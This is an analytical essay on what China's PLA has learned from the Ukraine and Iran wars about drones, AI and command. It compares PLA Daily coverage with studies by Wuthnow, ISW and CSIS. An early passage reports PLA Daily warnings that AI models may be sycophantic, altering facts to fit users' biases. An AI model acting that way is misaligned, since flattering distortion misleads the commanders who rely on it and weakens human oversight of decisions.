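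In 2026 the newspaper also published more practical reasons for caution. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports a PLA Daily warning that AI models may alter facts to match their users' biases. On 5 November another PLA Daily article argued that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. Both problems weaken the safeguard of leaving the final decision to a human commander, which helps little if the software has already told the commander what they wanted to hear.

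Lim's own interpretation connects the newspaper's message with Xi's purges. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. That left Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field, as the only one remaining of the six members Xi had appointed to the Commission in 2022. Lim argues that the purges and the turn to AI come from the same problem: Xi wants to control an army whose competence he doesn't fully trust. On this reading, Xi hopes machines will make up for the commanders he has removed.

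This is possible, but the counts can't test it. The Party made intelligentization a goal in 2017, and the growth in AI coverage that Lim measured came before the January announcement. Xi is also filling some of the gaps with people. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands by August, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

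### Iran as the "turning point"

The PLA Daily may now treat the Iran war as better evidence about AI than the war in Ukraine. In the first half of 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun their campaign against Iran, the newspaper published a commentary saying that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point". Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that the commentary presented the campaign as the first in which a military had used AI through the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessment. It urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, particularly for following the battlefield and predicting an enemy's intentions.

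If Iran was the first such case, four years of fighting in Ukraine had not provided one. The commentary therefore implies that Ukraine is weaker evidence than Iran about AI, though not about cheap drones, jamming or the speed of command at the front. Xu Fangming of the Academy of Military Sciences had made a milder claim in the PLA Daily on 13 April. According to Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*, Xu wrote that the conflict accelerated a shift from "human-led linear killing" to networks of sensors and weapons connected by AI. Writers affiliated with the PLA's air force drew on Iran, Ukraine and Gaza together, but Breaking Defense does not name the outlet that published their work.

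The phrase "turning point" seems too strong so far. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but that this neither brought strategic success nor fundamentally changed how the United States fights.

The PLA's choice of which war to use as a model could affect who gets to decide on a strike. Kuang Lasheng, another Academy researcher whom Breaking Defense cites, stresses that the AI the US used in Iran depended on years of intelligence collection and rehearsal before the war. Planners with that much preparation can use AI at headquarters to work through targets faster, and they have little need to give sergeants more authority. But a Ukrainian drone crew often finds a vehicle that nobody knew about ten minutes earlier, and the vehicle may be gone by the time headquarters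 approves the strike.

Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, also of the Academy, drew a different lesson from the same war by looking at Iran's side as the defender. They concluded that command should be distributed and have backup decision points, according to Breaking Defense. The PLA would need both if an enemy were destroying its headquarters, the situation Shi and Zhao had in mind in October.

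## How do Western analysts read these lessons?

Western analysts broadly agree that the PLA is studying the war closely, but they disagree about how much this has changed its plans and how quickly it acts on what it learns. Joel Wuthnow, writing in September 2022, expected the war mostly to confirm existing plans. ISW argued in June 2026 that the PLA's older beliefs distort the lessons it draws. In October 2026, two researchers writing for CSIS found that Chinese analysts notice new tactics within months, but the PLA usually needs a year or more to apply them. None of these studies relies on the PLA Daily alone, so their conclusions are about Chinese military thinking generally rather than the newspaper.

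### Wuthnow: mostly confirmation

Several months into the war, PLA officers had published almost nothing detailed about what the war meant for their own operations. *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine* (Wuthnow, 2022) therefore compared the lessons that foreign analysts were proposing for the PLA with what the PLA already planned.

Wuthnow drew eight possible lessons from six foreign analyses. They included better cooperation between the services, control of information, early strikes on Taiwan's leaders, and nuclear threats to keep the United States out. The PLA was already working on most of these. For example, it had put joint operations into its strategy in 1993, and its 2013 strategy textbook called information dominance the foundation for taking the initiative. Wuthnow expected the PLA to check its preparations because of Russia's failures, but not to change direction.

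None of the eight lessons concerns drones. In 2022 foreign analysts were more interested in Russia's logistics and morale, so Wuthnow's conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to cheap drones, which barely featured in the PLA's pre-war plans.

Wuthnow's warnings to other analysts have held up better. He argued that anyone who claims the war in Ukraine will change the PLA is assuming that its leaders are willing to learn. They were willing after the 1991 Gulf War, which shocked them into rewriting their strategy. But in 2022 they might have thought that the war in Ukraine was too unlike a war over Taiwan, or that China would never make Russia's mistakes. Wuthnow suggested that veterans of China's 1979 war with Vietnam, such as Zhang Youxia, whom Xi has since purged, might take an interest in the details of Russia's offensive.

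Such claims also assume that the Central Military Commission judges lessons on their merits. Wuthnow thought it possible, "and perhaps likely", that each service would instead find lessons to support what it already wanted: more soldiers for the ground forces, more money for the space and cyber units, and more weapons for the air force to use against air defences. Dai's 2023 article on Russian reform is an early example of this, if The Diplomat is right that the article was lobbying for the ground forces.

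Another assumption is that a better-prepared PLA would change China's decisions about war. But China's leaders might attack because of a crisis at home, or hold back for fear of sanctions, regardless of what the PLA had learned.

Wuthnow did identify a few lessons that could change the PLA's direction. The PLA might reconsider its move to brigades and battalions, pay more attention to deception, or prepare for a long war. Dai's article appeared only four months later and discussed Russia's return to divisions and its struggle in a war of attrition. The PLA Daily was therefore willing to print at least some lessons that did more than confirm the PLA's existing direction, although Dai presented them as Russia's.

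### ISW: old beliefs skew the lessons

ISW also thinks the PLA's existing plans influence the lessons it draws, but considers that influence more harmful. It argues that the PLA gives too much weight to the swarms and sophisticated drones it was already investing in, and too little to the cheap, attritable drones that dominate the front.

Besides the PLA Daily articles of March 2026, ISW draws on technical journals and new equipment. One journal article proposes uncrewed boats that clear mines before a landing, and another proposes an amphibious drone that crosses difficult ground by itself and supports fighting in cities. The PLA's new Type 076 ship, *Sichuan*, has an electromagnetic catapult and appeared in a February photograph with what was probably a large stealth drone. Chinese sources say the Jiutian, a drone that carries other drones, can coordinate 100 of them. ISW criticizes the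 journal articles for focusing on how each machine will survive, when the war has favored armies that can absorb the loss of their machines.

Not all of ISW's evidence fits this argument. It cites a Reuters report that China has converted more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones as a sign of the emphasis on swarms. But these jets, though expendable, fly under automatic control and don't have to coordinate with each other as drones in a swarm do. China has also copied Iran's Shahed attack drone, one of the war's best-known cheap weapons. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Chinese industry displayed the copy, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024.

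Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng's PLA Daily article shows that Chinese writers don't necessarily see swarms as an alternative to cheap drones. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from the American research organization CNA, lists low production cost, fewer casualties and easier operator training among the advantages that Chinese experts see in unmanned systems, including swarms.

ISW says that it looked at "some recent treatments" and did not attempt a comprehensive review. Such a sample is enough to show that a view exists inside the PLA, but not how common it is. ISW's wording is suitably cautious in places, as when it says "at least elements within the PLA" are "somewhat downplaying" cheap drones. Later accounts can be less cautious. Bloj (2026), in *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine pour l’Armée populaire*, puts "transitional phase" in quotation marks and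 attributes the view to the Chinese army as a whole.

ISW also concedes that the PLA's approach "may over time prove the better one". This is a large concession, because if swarms turn out to work, the articles that ISW now reads as evidence of bias will look like good forecasts. ISW can fairly claim only that PLA writers who cite the war in Ukraine as proof are claiming more than the evidence supports.

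### Are ISW's signs of change appearing?

ISW names several things that would show the PLA turning towards cheap drones:

- it buys small drones on the scale seen in Ukraine
- FPV drones appear more often in its publications and exercises
- it trains FPV pilots in large numbers, instead of keeping a small specialist force
- it creates FPV companies inside its existing combined-arms brigades

The PLA Daily's articles on cheap drones since July are some evidence for the second of these, as is ThePrint's *Cheap, deadly, mass-produced* (2026), which describes Chinese military analysts discussing how such drones disrupt conventional tactics. Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, published in March 2025, before ISW's report, also cited the PLA Daily on fibre-optic FPV drones.

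Exercises have changed too. At a training base in Yunnan, PLA soldiers have practised with fibre-optic FPV drones and drones that use machine vision to home in on targets, according to Militarnyi's *China's military is training with fiber-optic drones and homing systems*. Small commercial drones scouted for them and larger ones carried supplies, much as in Ukraine. A video from one base could be a showpiece, though. The Asia Society (2026) reports that the PLA used to hold one-off drone warfare exercises but has now made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements. This is stronger evidence, because the requirement also applies to units that aren't filmed.

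None of this shows how many pilots the PLA is training or how many FPV drones it is buying, and ISW's other signs depend on numbers like these.

### Lee and Bondar: quick to notice, slow to apply

*Learning Without Bleeding*, a CSIS study by Lee and Bondar (2026), measures how long lessons take to learn. Lilly Min-Chen Lee is a non-resident fellow at a Taiwanese research institute, and Kateryna Bondar is a senior fellow at CSIS. They analysed more than 90 Chinese-language items published by 45 outlets between July 2022 and August 2026, Dominguez (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post. The outlets ranged from the PLA Daily to the journals of China's missile, shipbuilding and aircraft corporations.

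Lee and Bondar followed five developments from the war: attacks by sea drones, fibre-optic FPV drones, FPV drones that intercept other drones, operations like Ukraine's "Spiderweb" raid on Russian airbases, and the organization of unmanned units. For each, they looked for the date it first appeared in combat, the date a Chinese analyst first described it, and the date related training or equipment first appeared publicly in the PLA.

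Lessons were usually first described within four months, but usually took a year or more to reach training, equipment or organization. Dominguez reports that defensive lessons reached new equipment fastest, and that many Chinese researchers studied the war from the position of the side under attack. Designers of air defences and harbour protection treated Ukraine's strikes on Russian ships and airfields as a preview of attacks on China.

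The sample's 90 items from 45 outlets average two per outlet, a tiny share of what these outlets print. They can show that someone had described a tactic by a certain date, but not how often Chinese writers discuss it or how quickly any one outlet, such as the PLA Daily, picked it up. If Lee and Bondar missed an earlier article, the true lag is shorter than four months.

An average of the longer lags leaves out lessons the PLA never applies, so it makes the PLA look quicker than it is. *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow* (Cheung, 2026), a study of Chinese research on Russia's adaptation, also warns that such writings don't predict what the PLA will do.

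### Sea drones and Spiderweb

A Ukrainian sea drone, a small uncrewed boat packed with explosives, washed ashore near the Russian naval base at Sevastopol in September 2022. According to Dominguez, the Chinese navy first drilled against such boats in August 2025, 35 months later. In April 2026, frigates from the Eastern Theater Command fired live ammunition at uncrewed boats.

The lag is 35 months if counted from the drone on the beach, but that drone had not sunk anything, and a navy might reasonably have waited to see whether the idea worked. The lag is 17 months if counted from March 2024, when Ukrainian sea drones sank a Russian patrol ship. The Jamestown Foundation cites that success in a study of what Chinese analysts learned from sea drones.

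The fastest PLA response that Lee and Bondar identify followed Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian strategic bomber bases on 1 June 2025 using drones it had smuggled into Russia and launched from there. Four and a half months later, a PLA brigade held a drill against a drone attack, with more than 20 drone operators taking part. CCTV reported the drill without mentioning Ukraine, and Lee and Bondar made the connection themselves.

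CCTV's silence is weak evidence either way, since PLA Daily writers also often don't name Ukraine when they probably have it in mind. The larger difficulty is that the PLA was practising against drones before Spiderweb. In June 2025, The Cipher Brief described a PLA exercise from the previous summer in which the defenders stopped only 40 percent of the drones, which alone would have been a good reason to hold another drill.

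Such a match could easily arise by chance. If Chinese media reported a counter-drone drill every six months on average, at random times, the chance of at least one report in the four and a half months after any given date would be 1 − e^(−4.5/6), or about 53 percent. The six-month average is only an assumption, but drills don't have to be very frequent for one to be likely within months of any famous attack.

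The content of the exercise would be stronger evidence of Spiderweb's influence than its timing. Ukraine hid the Spiderweb drones in trucks and launched them near their targets, deep inside Russia, where the usual defences facing outward from the border were little use. If the PLA brigade had to find a truck parked outside its own base, Spiderweb is very likely the reason, but a drill against drones approaching from a distance could have been planned before the raid. Militarnyi (2026) reports that the exercise was meant to counter "similar infiltrations", which would support the connection Lee and Bondar draw.

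By this standard, the slower case is the better evidence. Lee and Bondar found no naval drill against sea drones before August 2025, so there was no routine series of drills that could have included one by coincidence. Ukraine is the obvious explanation for why the navy came to see these boats as a threat, though the Houthis in Yemen had also used explosive boats against ships in the Red Sea.

It's too early to conclude from the contrast between 35 months and four and a half that the PLA is speeding up. The last of Lee and Bondar's sources appeared only 14 months after Spiderweb, so they could not have observed a 35-month lag for it. The two drills also required different equipment. A brigade can practise defending its base with what it already has, while a navy needs uncrewed boats to act as the enemy and ships to fire at them.

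New weapons are even harder to attribute to lessons from the war than drills are. Lee and Bondar count displays of anti-drone lasers and microwave weapons among the signs of learning, but Defense One (2025) had described several of these weapons before Spiderweb. One was Silent Hunter, a 30-kilowatt laser that can destroy low-flying drones up to 4 kilometres away and was already in use abroad. Some designs may also have come directly from Russia. *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes an investigation that found Russian designs for rocket-launched drones probably helped shape weapons China unveiled in 2025. If so, China would have learned from a Russian partner's drawings rather than from watching the war.

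### Did the war shape the April 2024 reorganization?

In April 2024 the PLA split its Strategic Support Force, which had run its space, cyber and electronic warfare units, into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. Singer and Graham wrote in their Defense One article *How China is Adopting Battlefield Lessons from Ukraine* (2024) that the war "shaped" this decision. They argued that the fighting in Ukraine had shown how much drones, electronic warfare and precision strikes depend on integrated networks. They also noted that Xi had since inspected the Information Support Force.

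The timing makes this possible, since the PLA had 26 months to watch the war. But the PLA had wanted better networks for at least a decade, as the 2013 textbook's line on information dominance shows. Xi's inspection shows that he values the new force, but not why he created it. He may have concluded that the old force, a product of his own earlier reforms, did not work well.

Wuthnow predicted in 2022 that the Strategic Support Force would use Ukraine to argue for more money. If it did, it was still disbanded. The war may have strengthened the case for reorganizing or affected the timing, but saying it "shaped" the reorganization is too strong without a speech or planning document that connects the two. The education reforms that Lee and Bondar report are a little easier to connect with drones, though not with Ukraine specifically. Dominguez reports that on 30 September the PLA set up a faculty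 of unmanned and intelligent engineering at its Army Engineering University.

### Where ISW and CSIS disagree

ISW describes an army that is resistant to change, while Lee and Bondar's CSIS study describes one that learns unusually systematically. Much of this apparent contradiction arises because they measure different things. ISW looks at which lessons the PLA prefers, while Lee and Bondar look at how long a lesson takes to have a visible effect. How quickly an army adopts a lesson doesn't show whether the lesson is a good one.

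ISW mostly discusses how the PLA would attack, with swarms, drone carriers and support for a landing on Taiwan, while Lee and Bondar's examples of the fastest learning are about defence. Both could be right if the PLA is learning to shoot down cheap drones while still preferring sophisticated ones for its own use.

Other research on the PLA's plans for attack partly supports ISW. CNA found that PLA and technical journals describe research, tests and exercises with drones and swarms for a possible invasion of Taiwan. *Autonomous Battlefield* adds that the PLA relied heavily on drones in simulated operations across the Taiwan Strait, which ended with precision-guided airdrops to support a landing. Jamestown presents these as lessons from Ukraine, but an invasion by sea has no close parallel there, so they may come more from older plans. Jamestown's October 2025 study found that China was moving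 decisively towards using sea drones itself, so its interest in them isn't purely defensive.

Western analysts disagree about Chinese views of cheap drones. Lee and Bondar report that Chinese analysts are studying the economics of mass production, FPV drones that are harder to jam, and the damage that inexpensive systems can do to concentrated forces. This is hard to reconcile with ISW's view that the PLA plays down such drones. The choice of sources may explain part of the disagreement, because an engineer at a company that makes small drones has more reason to write about them than an officer whose service has already invested in large ones.

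Neither study can settle the matter. ISW selected a handful of texts, and Lee and Bondar chose two kinds of FPV drone as cases before they started measuring, so their study can't show how much attention the PLA gives to FPV drones overall. A fairer test would compare how much space the PLA Daily has given to cheap piloted drones and to swarms across everything it has published on unmanned warfare since 2022, much as Lim did for articles on AI and commanders.

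The two studies largely agree on why the PLA learns slowly. According to Militarnyi, the CSIS study names the PLA's lack of combat experience and its rigid, centralized command as the main limits. ISW blames the same rigidity, and adds that about 60 percent of the senior officials Xi has purged came from the operational side of the PLA, where changes in how it fights would normally start. Slowness may do as much damage as bias in this kind of war, because if a PLA unit spends a year learning to stop one model of drone, the enemy may have already replaced it.
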